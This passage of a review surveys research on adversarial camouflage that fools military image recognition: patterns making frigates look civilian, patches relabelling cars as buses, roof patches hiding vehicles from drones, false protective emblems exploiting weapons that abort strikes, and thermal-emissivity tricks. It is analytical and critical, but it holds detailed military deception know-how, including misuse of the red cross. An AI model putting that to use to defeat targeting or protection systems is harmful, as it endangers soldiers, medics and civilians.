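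Most of the remaining work tries to make patterns less conspicuous to people. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes patches made with diffusion models, which gradually turn noise into an image. The attacker searches among the images the model can produce instead of adjusting each pixel freely, so the patch tends to look like an ordinary picture.

Patches that are harder to notice are usually less effective at deceiving a detector. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) alternated between steps that deceived a detector and steps that matched the patch's colours to the aircraft beneath it. With one colour-matching step for every deceptive step, the detector's average precision was 11%. With four, the patch was much harder to notice, but average precision was 68%. They used only five digital images.

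*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Fraunhofer IOSB, starts with colours that armies already print and arranges them in angular patches, like some existing camouflage. The computer places 256 points on a square and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point. The search can move the points but not change their colours, so it adjusts 512 coordinates, compared with 196,608 numbers if it could set the colour of every pixel freely.

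The experiment compared these patterns with random ones in the same colours on the clothes of computer-generated people. In one dark palette, the detector's average precision was 0.70 with the random pattern and 0.26 with the computed one, so the arrangement of the shapes caused the difference. The patterns also worked on related detectors, though the average loss ranged from 0.18 to 0.51. Replacing the palette but keeping the shapes removed most of the effect, and even one colour could be changed only slightly without weakening it. Mud, fading or a poor batch of dye might therefore ruin such a pattern, but the experiment did not test printed cloth.

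## Patterns that make a classifier call a warship civilian

Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) computed patterns meant to make software label frigates as civilian ships, whereas most computed patterns are meant to hide an object from a detector. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels* (2019), Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues found their patterns very effective against the classifier used to compute them. Two papers followed in 2020, one on degraded patterns and one on other classifiers.

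### Ship photographs and a marked area of hull

The paper on other classifiers, *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020), describes the method most fully. The researchers used greyscale versions of photographs from shipspotting.com, where enthusiasts post pictures of ships. They trained seven classifiers, all of them ResNets, a standard kind of image-recognition network that comes in several depths. They trained three broad classifiers, with 18, 34 and 50 layers, to separate military from civilian ships, using 68,000 civilian and 25,000 military photographs. They trained four narrow classifiers, including one with 101 layers, only on 1,800 frigates and 1,800 cruise ships.

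The researchers excluded from the military set any type of ship that might also serve in civilian shipping, so the broad classifiers never had to learn the hardest cases. To qualify for the experiment, a classifier could make at most three errors on 100 frigates and 91 cruise ships, an accuracy of at least 98.4%. The same test applied to the broad classifiers, so their scores do not show how well they handled tankers or fishing boats.

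A second network, the generator, produced the patterns. On 500 photographs of frigates, the researchers marked by hand the area it could change. To roughly imitate paint, they blurred the edges of this area and made the pattern 90% opaque, so a tenth of each pixel's brightness still came from the real ship. A classifier then scored the altered photograph, and training adjusted the generator to make the frigate look more civilian to the classifier. The researchers froze the classifier, so only the generator improved, whereas both networks keep learning in most systems of this type, called generative adversarial networks.

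As controls, they pasted a checkerboard and pieces of cruise ships into the marked area. Every classifier still confidently labelled the frigates as military, so neither covering part of the ship nor adding a piece of a real civilian ship was enough to change its label.

### Results on six frigates

Løkken and colleagues trained one generator against the broad 18-layer classifier and another against the narrow one. Both generators produced striped patterns, and the researchers tested each pattern on photographs of six frigates.

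| Classifier tested | Pattern computed against the broad 18-layer classifier | Pattern computed against the narrow 18-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, 18 layers | Easily fooled (white-box) | No effect |
| Broad, 34 layers | Much the same as on the narrow one | No effect |
| Broad, 50 layers | Less confident about one frigate | No effect |
| Narrow, 18 layers | Fooled by 1 of 6 | Fooled by 5 of 6 (white-box) |
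| Narrow, 34 layers | Much the same as on the broad one | Fooled by 1 of 6 |
| Narrow, 50 layers | Affected more than the broad one | Less reliable |

The pattern computed against the narrow classifier had no effect on the broad ones, even the one with the same 18-layer design. The researchers attribute this to the generator's training data, which lacked the other kinds of ship that the broad classifiers could recognize. A military that computed its patterns against an easy substitute classifier could therefore get excellent results in its own tests but fail to fool an enemy's classifier at sea.

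A pattern computed on the broad data affected the narrow 50-layer classifier more than the broad one, which the researchers did not expect. The narrow classifier may have been fragile, since both patterns affected it. The researchers call these results somewhat inconclusive.

They trained a third generator against all four narrow classifiers at once. With its pattern applied, each classifier labelled at least two of the six frigates civilian and at least one military, though several of the military labels were uncertain. They tested the pattern only on the four classifiers used to compute it, so the test does not show whether a pattern computed against several classifiers also works on a classifier that was not used to compute it.

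Løkken and colleagues say this last experiment aimed to make the classifiers less confident, with a "military" score below 25%. But the classifiers had only two labels, so any confidence lost from "military" went to "civilian", and a military score below 25% meant a civilian score above 75%. If the classifiers had also had a label for background or unknown objects, some of that confidence might have gone there, and the frigate would have been hidden or referred to a person instead of passing as civilian.

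### Degraded patterns and the limits of the tests

A real pattern would fade, get dirty and often be seen through haze. *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Brattli and colleagues, 2020) tested degraded patterns and found that more degradation made the classifier harder to fool. Lower contrast or resolution weakened the patterns more than added noise or clutter did. Haze, which lowers contrast, and distance, which lowers resolution, are two of the most common conditions at sea. The paper's first results also suggest that training new generators on degraded images makes the patterns more robust.

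With only six test photographs, the success rates are very uncertain. By a standard statistical estimate, five successes in six are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, and no successes in six with any rate up to about 39%. The experiment therefore supports the large difference between the white-box attack on the narrow classifier and the failure against the broad ones, but it is too small to distinguish one success in six from none. The six photographs also appear to be the ones that the paper uses to illustrate the marked areas in the training set, and the paper does not say that the researchers kept them out of training.

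The researchers added every pattern to photographs digitally rather than painting it on a ship. A digital stripe has exactly the computed brightness, whereas the brightness of paint on a curved, wet hull changes with the light. A colour camera would also give the classifier colour information, which the greyscale patterns were not computed to control. The classifiers received photographs already framed around a ship, but a coastal camera or a missile has to find the ship first.

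A human observer still recognizes a striped frigate as a frigate. The researchers compare their patterns with the dazzle camouflage of the world wars, which made a ship's course, speed and distance harder to judge but did not necessarily make it harder to see.

### Cars labelled as buses

Against a detector, a class change also has to leave the box around the object intact. Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, managed it with a square patch on a car's bonnet, which made the detector YOLOv5s label the car a bus. Their search minimised

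0.2 × (error on "car") + 0.8 × (error on "bus") + 3 × (total variation).

The first term falls as the car score falls, and the second falls as the bus score rises. The bus score gets four times the weight because the detector would discard the box if the car score dropped too quickly for the bus label to take over. The search also has to follow every box that overlaps the car, whatever its current label. Following only the boxes still labelled "car" reduced the share of cars relabelled as buses from 94.6% to 55.3%.

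Those figures come from road-camera video with the patch added digitally. A patch of random colours changed 4.2% of labels. Printed patches on two toy cars succeeded 95.9% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a random pattern. A version designed to produce the label "truck" worked on 88.9% of cars in the video. Shapira and colleagues also mention emergency vehicles as a possible target label, but they tested only buses and trucks.

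The patch computed on YOLOv5s transferred poorly to other detectors. It worked on about 10% of cars with YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, and on 47.8% with Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. A patch computed against all three YOLO versions worked on 78% to 88% of cars with those three and on 56.9% with Faster R-CNN, which was not used to compute it. This is better evidence than the Norwegian test that computing a pattern against several models helps it transfer, although it concerns cars and buses.

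Even the original detector gave 12.2% of the cars in the video both labels at once. This would be dangerous for a military truck, because the operator would see a civilian truck and a military one in the same place.

### Drone boats that stayed hostile

Few researchers published class-change experiments on ships or vehicles in 2025 or 2026. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) used printed patches to make a detector report red traffic lights as green, and also tested printed patches on real lights. In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) worked on patches that disrupt ship detectors in overhead images, but they aimed to make the attack stronger and more transferable, not to get ships labelled as civilian.

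The closest recent test to the Norwegian one is in *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026). Reifschneider tried to make a shore camera's software label uncrewed attack boats approaching a port as fishing or pleasure boats. He trained three detectors on 25,262 images of vessels, including 261 from a collection of uncrewed boats. Without patches, the detectors labelled these boats correctly 84% to 96% of the time. He then digitally added patches to the lower hull, typically with sides 35% as long as the shorter side of the box around the boat. Such a patch covers about 4% of a box that is three times as long as it is high.

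None of 420 attempts produced a civilian label such as fishing boat or pleasure boat, but some patches hid the hostile boat by making its detection box disappear. Patches designed with full knowledge of the detector did this in 18% of attempts on a small YOLO model and 23% on a large one. Patches computed on one of these models and tested on the other hid the boat in 18% to 29% of attempts. Against a detector of a different design, they hid it in 5% to 8%.

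Reifschneider suggests that smaller targets, less training data, different detectors or different viewing conditions may explain why Shapira's patches changed labels and his did not, but he did not test these explanations separately. He warns that his result does not prove that patches cannot change labels at sea. The 420 attempts reused a few dozen photographs and one method of making patches.

A boat that the camera mislabels is much more dangerous to a port with radar than one the camera misses. If radar tracks a boat that the camera does not report, a simple comparison raises an alarm. If the camera reports a fishing boat at that position, the two readings seem to match. An attacker can get that label without computing an adversarial pattern, by using a real fishing boat. Houthi forces in Yemen have used fishing boats in attacks on merchant ships in the Red Sea, and some attack boats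 carried dummies that could make them look crewed.

### When the label is a red cross

No researchers in these experiments tried to obtain the label "ambulance" or to imitate a protective emblem such as the red cross or red crescent, which marks medical personnel, vehicles and buildings that forces must not attack. The emblem would be a more valuable label than "civilian truck", and in some ways easier to obtain.

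Armies often use the same armoured vehicle for combat units and for medics. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) shows two British FV434s, one belonging to engineers and the other to medics, that differ mainly in a few small emblems. Software would have to rely on those emblems to tell the vehicles apart, and anyone with red and white paint can copy them. A false medical vehicle already has the right shape, whereas the frigate experiments had to overcome all the visual features that identify a frigate.

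The emblem has to be legible, however. If each pixel covers 0.4 m, a cross one metre wide is two or three pixels across, too few to show its shape. Hinck and colleagues put the range at which sensors can recognise passive signs at about 100 m, which a missile flying at 250 m/s covers in 0.4 seconds. Some weapons do not use emblems to identify targets. The SMArt 155 artillery shell attacks an object without human confirmation if it meets two of the three criteria of shape, material and temperature. A medical vehicle built on a combat chassis could meet all three, and a painted cross, real or false, would not protect it.

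### Weapons that hold fire

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, want weapons to recognise protected objects and abort strikes on them. In this "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, people still choose the target. The weapon can only abort a strike, and only for a short list of reasons, such as a protective emblem, a protected site or a sign of surrender. Galliott and Scholz argue that this leaves less room for fatal errors than more ambitious designs, in which software would weigh every consideration to judge whether an attack is permissible under the laws of war.

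Such a weapon would be easier to deceive than a system that sorts trucks into military and civilian. Detecting a red cross somewhere in the target area would be enough to stop the strike, even if the truck were still labeled military. Brown and colleagues expected their toaster sticker to have only this effect on a detector, adding a detection without changing the existing one. The double labels that spoiled some of Shapira's results would count as successes against this weapon.

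A low detection threshold makes the weapon easier to fool. Designers would want it to abort even on a weak detection, to avoid hitting hospitals with faded or partly hidden emblems. Suppose a dirty but genuine cross and a pattern on a launcher both score 0.3. A threshold of 0.2 would protect the launcher along with the hospital, but raising it to 0.5 to stop the deception would leave the hospital unprotected too.

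Galliott and Scholz respond to the objection about false emblems by calling their use perfidy. Even a use that isn't perfidy under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I is illegal, because Article 38 forbids improper use of the emblem. They also point out that a conspicuous cross attracts attention, so an army could search for new ones by wide-area surveillance and check them with the Red Cross. Their main safeguard is that the weapon should react only to protected objects that its planners did not expect. It would ignore a cross on a launcher if analysts had already decided the cross was false, but if the cross was new, it would abort and record why so that people could investigate.

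This limits how often the same trick works, but the first aborted strike may give a mobile launcher the few minutes it needs to drive away. The safeguard works better for buildings, because they stay in place while analysts check with the Red Cross.

Galliott and Scholz also consider adversarial paint. It could make a weapon detect a red cross that people cannot see, or make a real cross unreadable to the weapon with marks that look like weathering. Obscuring a real cross in this way would expose a hospital or ambulance to attack. They were sceptical of the threat because the altered stop signs of Eykholt and colleagues had failed against detectors, and they doubted that a pattern could defeat a detector at every angle, range and light level. Shapira's experiment weakens the first argument, since a printed patch changed the labels that a detector gave to toy cars. The second argument remains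 reasonable, because no experiment described here comes close to success under all conditions.

As a remedy, they propose publishing the software and its training images worldwide, so that researchers can find and repair weaknesses and poorer countries can adopt the system cheaply. But this would also give every attacker white-box access, which made a large difference in the Norwegian tests.

To rely less on pictures, Hinck and colleagues propose that a hospital constantly transmit a radar signal with a secure code. An approaching weapon would check the code and the hospital's position against a database, exchange a second radio signal with a tag at the site, and then break off the attack. A painted pattern could not pass this check, and the issuer could revoke a stolen code. The drawbacks are that weapons would need extra sensors and a working link to the database, and that people could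 not see or photograph misuse of the signal.

The scheme does not work for ambulances and medics on the move, because the database cannot list their positions. For them, Hinck and colleagues consider putting radio tags on all weapons and treating units without a tag as protected. They acknowledge that every country would have to take part. Even then, a soldier could gain protection by removing the tag from his rifle. They also suggest recognising medics and the wounded from camera images, but warn that an enemy could secretly add manipulated pictures to the training data to create gaps in the protection.

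Current practice lags well behind these proposals. The US Defense Department has no specific requirement that targeting software recognise aid workers, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in April 2026. The article calls for pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. It concedes that enemies may misuse emblems but argues that their crimes would not remove the duty to protect civilians. A launcher with a well-painted false cross would get the same result in such a test as a real ambulance, so the test would have to include false emblems to measure how easily the software could be deceived.

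## Adversarial patterns on vehicles and aircraft seen from above

Researchers who put patterns on vehicles and aircraft seen from above nearly always try to hide them from the detector, unlike the Norwegian team, which wanted its frigates labelled civilian. Often the detector has no civilian label. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked one detector whose only label was "HMMWV", a US military utility vehicle, and another whose only labels were sedan, pickup, other and unknown. A third had 60 labels, but it labelled the same Jeep a haul truck, a truck or a building depending on the view, and that instability makes it hard to force a particular label.

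A patch that hides an object is also easier to compute than one that changes its label. The search only has to make the detector report nothing, while Shapira's car-to-bus patch had to change the label and preserve the box around the car.

Hiding an aircraft from detection software can be nearly as useful as having the software label it civilian. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) expect software to screen drone footage and forward only its detections to an operator. The operator would then not see an aircraft the software missed unless someone also watched the raw footage.

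### Patches on parked aircraft

Adhikari and colleagues, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and three universities, chose aircraft because they are hard to cover with nets. They digitally added patches to aircraft in satellite and Google Earth images, then ran the YOLOv2 detector on them. Like Thys and colleagues, they treated the detections on the unaltered images as correct and compared their patches with noise patches of the same size.

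| Patch | Share of the box around the aircraft | Average precision with noise | Average precision with the computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch hid aircraft best, but about half of its effect came from covering them, while nearly all of the small patch's effect came from its pattern. Two smaller patches with about the same total area did no better than one. Shrinking the large pattern to the size of the small one reduced its advantage over noise from 47 points to 24. This was an early sign that such patterns depend on the size for which they were computed.

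They did not print a patch, but expected one to work outdoors because similar patches had hidden people from detectors on the ground.

### How many pixels a patch gets

A drone's camera sees a patch from much further away than a surveillance camera does, and so records less of its detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a camera with an 84-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, similar to that of a common commercial drone. When this camera points straight down, each pixel covers about 1/711 of the altitude. For a patch two metres wide, that gives:

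| Altitude | Ground covered by one pixel | Width of the patch | Pixels in the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.8 cm | 71 pixels | About 5,100 |
| 40 m | 5.6 cm | 36 pixels | About 1,300 |
| 60 m | 8.4 cm | 24 pixels | About 560 |
| 120 m | 16.9 cm | 12 pixels | About 140 |

Viewing angle also matters, because a flat roof seen from 70 degrees off the vertical appears only about a third as long. A patch that measures 36 by 36 pixels from directly overhead would measure 36 by 12 from that angle at the same distance.

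Shrestha and colleagues used a patch with 256 dots of colour along each side. At 40 m, one pixel averages about seven dots in each direction, so finer detail is lost. They therefore blurred the patch during the search and kept it close to a plausible printed design, which left only 1,386 numbers to adjust.

They also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure how their printer changed them, and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then computed one patch from an idealised set of colours and another from the colours the printer could produce, keeping every other setting the same. The printable colours made the patch less effective against two of four detectors but more effective against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

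Neither patch did much against detectors. In the best case, YOLOv8n missed 6.3% of vehicles with the computed patch, compared with 3.7% with an ordinary decal of the same size. The test was demanding, because the researchers computed the patches for views within 8 degrees of the vertical but tested them at up to 70 degrees. It also used only three simulated vehicles. On one, a box truck with a plain roof, the patches made a segmentation model recognise more of the vehicle, apparently because any object on the roof helped the model.

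### A printed patch in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at RAND, designed printed patches to cause false detections on the patches themselves and to suppress detections of real objects nearby. They fixed patches up to four feet (1.2 m) square to the roof of a Jeep Wrangler and also laid patches along its route. A drone followed the Jeep around a property in the Californian desert and filmed 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 m). The researchers ran four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on the footage.

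The patches worked very well on stored images. With the version trained on aerial photographs of cars, mean average precision was 0.45 without a patch, 0.27 with a large random patch and 0.00 with the computed patch. In the desert footage, the researchers found no frame in which a printed patch worked.

Scale was the most likely reason the printed patches failed. Printing had not destroyed the pattern, because close-up phone photographs of the patches produced false detections. The landscape was not the cause either, because patches pasted digitally into the desert images worked. One patch was 160 pixels wide on satellite images whose pixels cover 30 cm each, equivalent to an object 48 m across. The printed version was 40 times smaller. In a digital test, resizing a patch to 89.5% of its original size was enough to cancel its effect.

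If the drone's camera had the same field of view as the one Shrestha and colleagues simulated, the four-foot patch would have been only about 11 pixels wide from 400 feet, even in a frame 1,920 pixels across. Bright sun also caused glare, and dust and trees sometimes partly hid the Jeep. The experiment did not measure these effects separately.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial patches pose no immediate threat to such systems. This is a broad conclusion to draw from patches computed at the wrong scale. They designed only one patch to withstand changes in size, from half to double, and it did no better. That range was far too narrow for a fortyfold difference in scale. They also argue, independently of scale, that a patch is worth using only if it outperforms ordinary camouflage, which is easier to make and doesn't require knowledge of the enemy's model.

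### Real cars from 40 and 60 metres

Other researchers have had more success at lower altitudes. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes printed patches placed on car roofs or on the ground around cars, whereas earlier aerial studies had tested patches only digitally. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the patches worked on real cars.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare patches on a car's roof with patches on the ground. They used a white-box attack against a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead images of cars. The roof patch was a 1.19 by 0.84 m sheet of paper, and the ground patch was three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide. They filmed real cars from a height of about 40 m in a side street and from a drone at about 60 m in a car park.

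On stored images, the strips around the car lowered the detector's objectness score by 86% on average, and the roof patch lowered it by 73%. Outdoors, the roof patch was more effective. In the side street, cars with the roof patch kept 20% to 34% of their normal score, while cars surrounded by strips kept 43% in one test and 75% in another. The strips also work only while the car is parked.

Sunlight sometimes made the roof patch much less effective. In the car park, a car in the shade kept 21% of its detection score, but two tests in the sun gave 51% and 75%. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5, keeping 21% lowers its score to 0.19, well below the threshold. Keeping 75% leaves it at about 0.68, so the detector still reports it. Movement had less effect than sunlight, as one car kept 34% of its score while driving and 25% while parked in the sun, and another kept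 29% in both cases.

These averages do not show how often a car was hidden. Some of the reduction probably came from simply covering the roof, since a random patch in the same place lowered the score by 29% on stored images. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results cites an earlier publication, so the measurements may not be new.

They also tried adding artificial rain, snow and fog to the training images and concluded that this was unnecessary, but their data are less clear. With weather training, the roof patch lowered the score by an average of 54%, compared with 73% without it. But the detector's average precision also fell, from 6.0% to 4.1%, so by that measure the patch hid cars slightly better. Weather training lowered average precision for the other placements too.

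The successes at 40 and 60 m are compatible with the failure at 122 m. The roof patch was computed at roughly the size the camera would see, and the search for it included variations in size, angle and brightness. An army that doesn't know how high the enemy's drone will fly cannot match the patch to the view as closely.

### Tests on toy cars

Many "physical" tests use scale models, which is reasonable in principle because a 1:24 model photographed from 50 cm fills as much of the picture as a real car photographed from 12 m. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, US Army engineers Yu and Chopra altered the appearance of 1:35 plastic models of the M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier, then photographed the models with a smartphone and tested a classifier on the pictures. They call the work an initial foray into how such changes degrade a classifier's performance.

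Lou and colleagues built their simulation from photographs and separated surface colour from lighting. They printed their camouflage as stickers for a 1:24 model Audi and photographed it from 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to 5 to 12 m for a real car. To match the view from a drone at 400 feet (about 120 m), they would have had to photograph the model from about 5 m away. Their photographs were also taken too close for haze to be noticeable.

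Even under these favourable conditions, the camouflage was less effective on the toy car than in simulation. It lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 0.53 to 0.02 in simulation, a 96% reduction, and from 0.91 to 0.28 on the toy car, a 69% reduction.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also used YOLOv3 and 1:24 models. Lou and colleagues tested this older method on their own car and found that its effect depended heavily on lighting. The detector's average precision was 0.23 in normal light, 0.64 in strong light and 0.82 in low light. With their own pattern, it was 0.18, 0.30 and 0.36, which suggests that including lighting in the simulation helps.

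Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, and none of them worked. They calculate that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, which corresponds to about 21 failed attempts at the usual 95% confidence level. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test was too small to show whether the decals performed worse than expected.

### The cost of a practical pattern

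The most effective patterns tend to be the hardest to put on a vehicle. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, measured this trade-off on simulated cars. They attacked RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 together, using aerial-style images at 12.5 cm per pixel.

They limited the patterns' smallest detail to squares of about 15 cm, which a crew could apply as stickers, and the colours to five taken from the background. They left the windows clear so that the driver could see. They also tried changing the car's shape by pushing parts of its surface outwards.

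Their success rate is the number of cars the detector found before the change minus the number it found after, divided by the number it found before. They computed the patterns with a simple renderer, software that turns a 3D model into an image, and tested them again with a more realistic one.

| Change to the car | Success, simple renderer | Success, realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pattern | 95.8% | 70.0% |
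| 15 cm squares | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| 15 cm squares, few computed colours, clear windows | 68.4% | 42.2% |
| 15 cm squares, five background colours, clear windows | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random 15 cm squares in five background colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| Changed shape, ordinary paint | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Changed shape, 15 cm squares in five background colours | 89.3% | 77.9% |

Using large squares lowered the pattern's success rate only a little, probably because the camera could hardly distinguish smaller ones. Leaving the windows clear, with no other restriction, lowered it much more, from 95.8% to 75.8% in the simple renderer and from 70.0% to 44.4% in the realistic one.

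Yeghiazaryan and colleagues rated five-colour squares with clear windows as their most practical pattern. It hid 45% of cars in the realistic images, a little over twice the rate for random squares that covered the windows as well. Changing the car's shape was more effective, but it is expensive and can make a vehicle hard to operate. Combining a changed shape with the five-colour squares gave almost the same result with half the deformation. The researchers based the practicality ratings on their own judgement and did not build any of the designs.

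### Whole surfaces and small patches

A patch covers only a small area, so it usually needs strong colours and contrast to be effective. When Adhikari and colleagues computed a less colourful version of their small patch, it lost much of its effect. A pattern that covers the whole vehicle can spread smaller changes over many more pixels.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to recolour entire vehicles. The designs imitate either the ground beside the vehicle or something typical of the scene, such as trees in a car park. The generator first learns to copy that appearance and then to lower the detector's score.

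Designs based on the surroundings lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision from 98.3% to 18.3% on aerial photographs from New Zealand. Without the step that targets the detector, average precision was still 92.4%, so resembling the ground contributed little by itself. Two kinds of small patch left average precision at 89.2% and 96.5%.

This comparison favours the whole-surface method because Fang and colleagues made a new design for every photograph, while each patch had to work on all of them. In practice, a crew cannot repaint a truck each time it moves. A fairer test kept each vehicle's appearance fixed and moved it digitally between five backgrounds of the same type. Average precision fell from 99.5% to 38.2% in these pictures, which were not aerial.

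The designs also worked against other models. Those computed against Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv8's average precision on the aerial photographs from 95.4% to 19.3%. AI models that answer questions about images recognised that a vehicle was present in only 10.7% of cases, down from 96.3%. Lou and colleagues' camouflage had a much weaker effect on two large, broadly trained detection models, lowering average precision from 90% to 74% on DINO and from 94% to 67% on GLIP. The difference may be partly because the cars in the New Zealand photographs were only about 36 pixels long, while Lou's simulated cameras were at most 20 m away.

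Fang and colleagues tested their images physically by projecting them onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room. All 15 attempts counted as successes, but in the aerial scenes a car counted as hidden if the detector gave it a confidence score below 0.948. Some cars scored as high as about 0.55, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 might have reported them. Using a projector also avoids the problems of paint, glare and sunlight.

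People judged that these designs matched the chosen surroundings or object better than those from two rival methods, although one rival did about as well on aerial photographs when the designs were based on the surroundings. Because the participants already knew where the vehicle was, their answers do not show whether an operator watching drone footage would overlook it. A conspicuous patch is a reasonable choice if nobody watches the footage, but it may attract a human viewer's attention.

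In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed clothing patterns for drone views, using colours close to military greens, yellows and greys. On digital images, a pattern computed against Faster R-CNN hid 93% of people from that detector, 56% from YOLOv9 and 40% from YOLOv3. Training at several image sizes raised the rate on Faster R-CNN from 59% to 93%. The researchers also printed a shirt and trousers and filmed a person wearing them from a drone. In the digital tests, however, the simulated camera pointed only 2 to 18 degrees below the horizontal, so those results provide little evidence about a drone directly overhead.

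The patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* also use military colours. The paper explicitly does not claim physical stealth, and it calls for tests of printing, colour accuracy and folds in the cloth, as well as tests with human observers. None of the experiments above tested a vehicle pattern after weeks of mud and fading.

### The experiments side by side

All of these experiments used visible light.

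| Year | Study | Object | Sensor | Physical or digital | Goal | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Adhikari and colleagues | Parked aircraft | Satellite and aerial cameras | Digital | Hiding | Small patch: average precision 38%, against 94% with noise |
| 2021 | *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* | Cars | Overhead camera | Both | Hiding | Patches also worked on real cars |
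| 2022 | Hartnett and colleagues | Jeep | Drone camera, mostly at 122 m | Both | Hiding and false alarms | Strong digital effect; no success with printed patches |
| 2022 | Yu and Chopra | 1:35 models of military vehicles | Smartphone camera | Physical, scale models | Degrading a classifier | Exploratory test |
| 2022 | Wise and Plested | Aircraft | Camera images | Digital | Hiding | Patches with limited colour change made aircraft harder to detect |
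| 2024 | Yeghiazaryan and colleagues | Cars | Simulated overhead camera | Digital | Hiding | In realistic images, 70% success unrestricted, 45% with the most practical pattern |
| 2025 | *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* | Cars | Simulated and real cameras | Both, 1:24 models | Hiding | In a later test, average precision 0.23 in normal light and 0.82 in low light |
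| 2026 | Lou and colleagues | Cars | Simulated and real cameras | Both, 1:24 model | Hiding | Average precision 0.02 in simulation, 0.28 on the model |
| 2026 | Fang and colleagues | Cars and other vehicles | Aerial and ground cameras | Both, projected onto models | Hiding | On aerial images, average precision fell from 98% to 18% |
| 2026 | Woo and Lee | Cars | Cameras at about 40 and 60 m | Both, full size | Hiding | Roof patches left 20% to 75% of the normal score outdoors |
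| 2026 | Yan and colleagues | People in patterned clothing | Simulated and drone cameras | Both, full size | Hiding | 93% digital success on the detector used to compute the pattern |
| 2026 | Shrestha and colleagues | Cars and trucks | Simulated drone camera; camera above models | Both, die-cast models | Hiding | At most 2.6 points of net effect on detectors; no physical success |

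## Heat, radar and combined sensors

The patterns in the previous section change how a vehicle reflects visible light, but armies also search with thermal cameras, imaging radar and laser ranging, which measure other properties. A pattern that hides a truck from a colour camera may not affect these sensors.

| Sensor | What it measures | Effect of ordinary paint | What a deception has to alter |
|---|---|---|---|
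| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation from warm surfaces | Little, except through heating by the sun | Surface temperature or material |
| Imaging radar | Radio echoes | Almost none | Metal surfaces and their angles, or added reflectors |
| Laser ranging | Distances to many points on a surface | Changes the strength of some returns, but not the distances | Shape |

### Thermal cameras

A warm surface emits infrared radiation with a power per square metre of εσT⁴, where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface gives off at the same temperature. Most ordinary paints have an emissivity near 0.9 whatever their colour, so repainting a hot engine cover hardly changes its thermal image. To change the image, the deceiver has to heat or cool the surface, or cover it with a material of different emissivity.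 *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives an emissivity of about 0.15 for coated aluminium and 0.90 for industrial ceramics.

A surface that emits less thermal radiation reflects more of the radiation around it. Suppose two panels on a truck are both at 40°C and the surroundings are at 10°C. To a thermal camera, the panel with an emissivity of 0.90 appears to be at about 37°C, and the one with an emissivity of 0.15 at about 15°C. If the truck has cooled to 10°C, both panels look the same and the pattern disappears. Huang and colleagues expect the contrast to stay stable from −20°C to 50°C, but they assume that the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings, which may not be true of a truck parked overnight.

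Colour does matter in sunshine, because dark surfaces absorb more heat. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, calculate the surface temperature as

(αG/εσ + T₀⁴)^¼,

where α is the share of sunlight absorbed, G is the strength of the sunlight and T₀ is the air temperature. In sunlight of 800 watts per square metre and air at 20°C, this gives 47°C for white paint and 110°C for black. Real surfaces stay cooler because the formula leaves out cooling by the air. At night G is zero, and every colour has the same temperature.

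The team, which included researchers at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, used this effect to make one printed board work in both visible and infrared light. They photographed coloured foam boards with both kinds of camera, trained a small network to predict the thermal image from the colours, and searched for a pattern that lowered detection scores in both images. They then put 1.2 m square boards on car roofs and filmed the cars from drones. The boards worked at distances of 10 to 100 m, as long as the angle between board and camera stayed below about 50 to 60 degrees.

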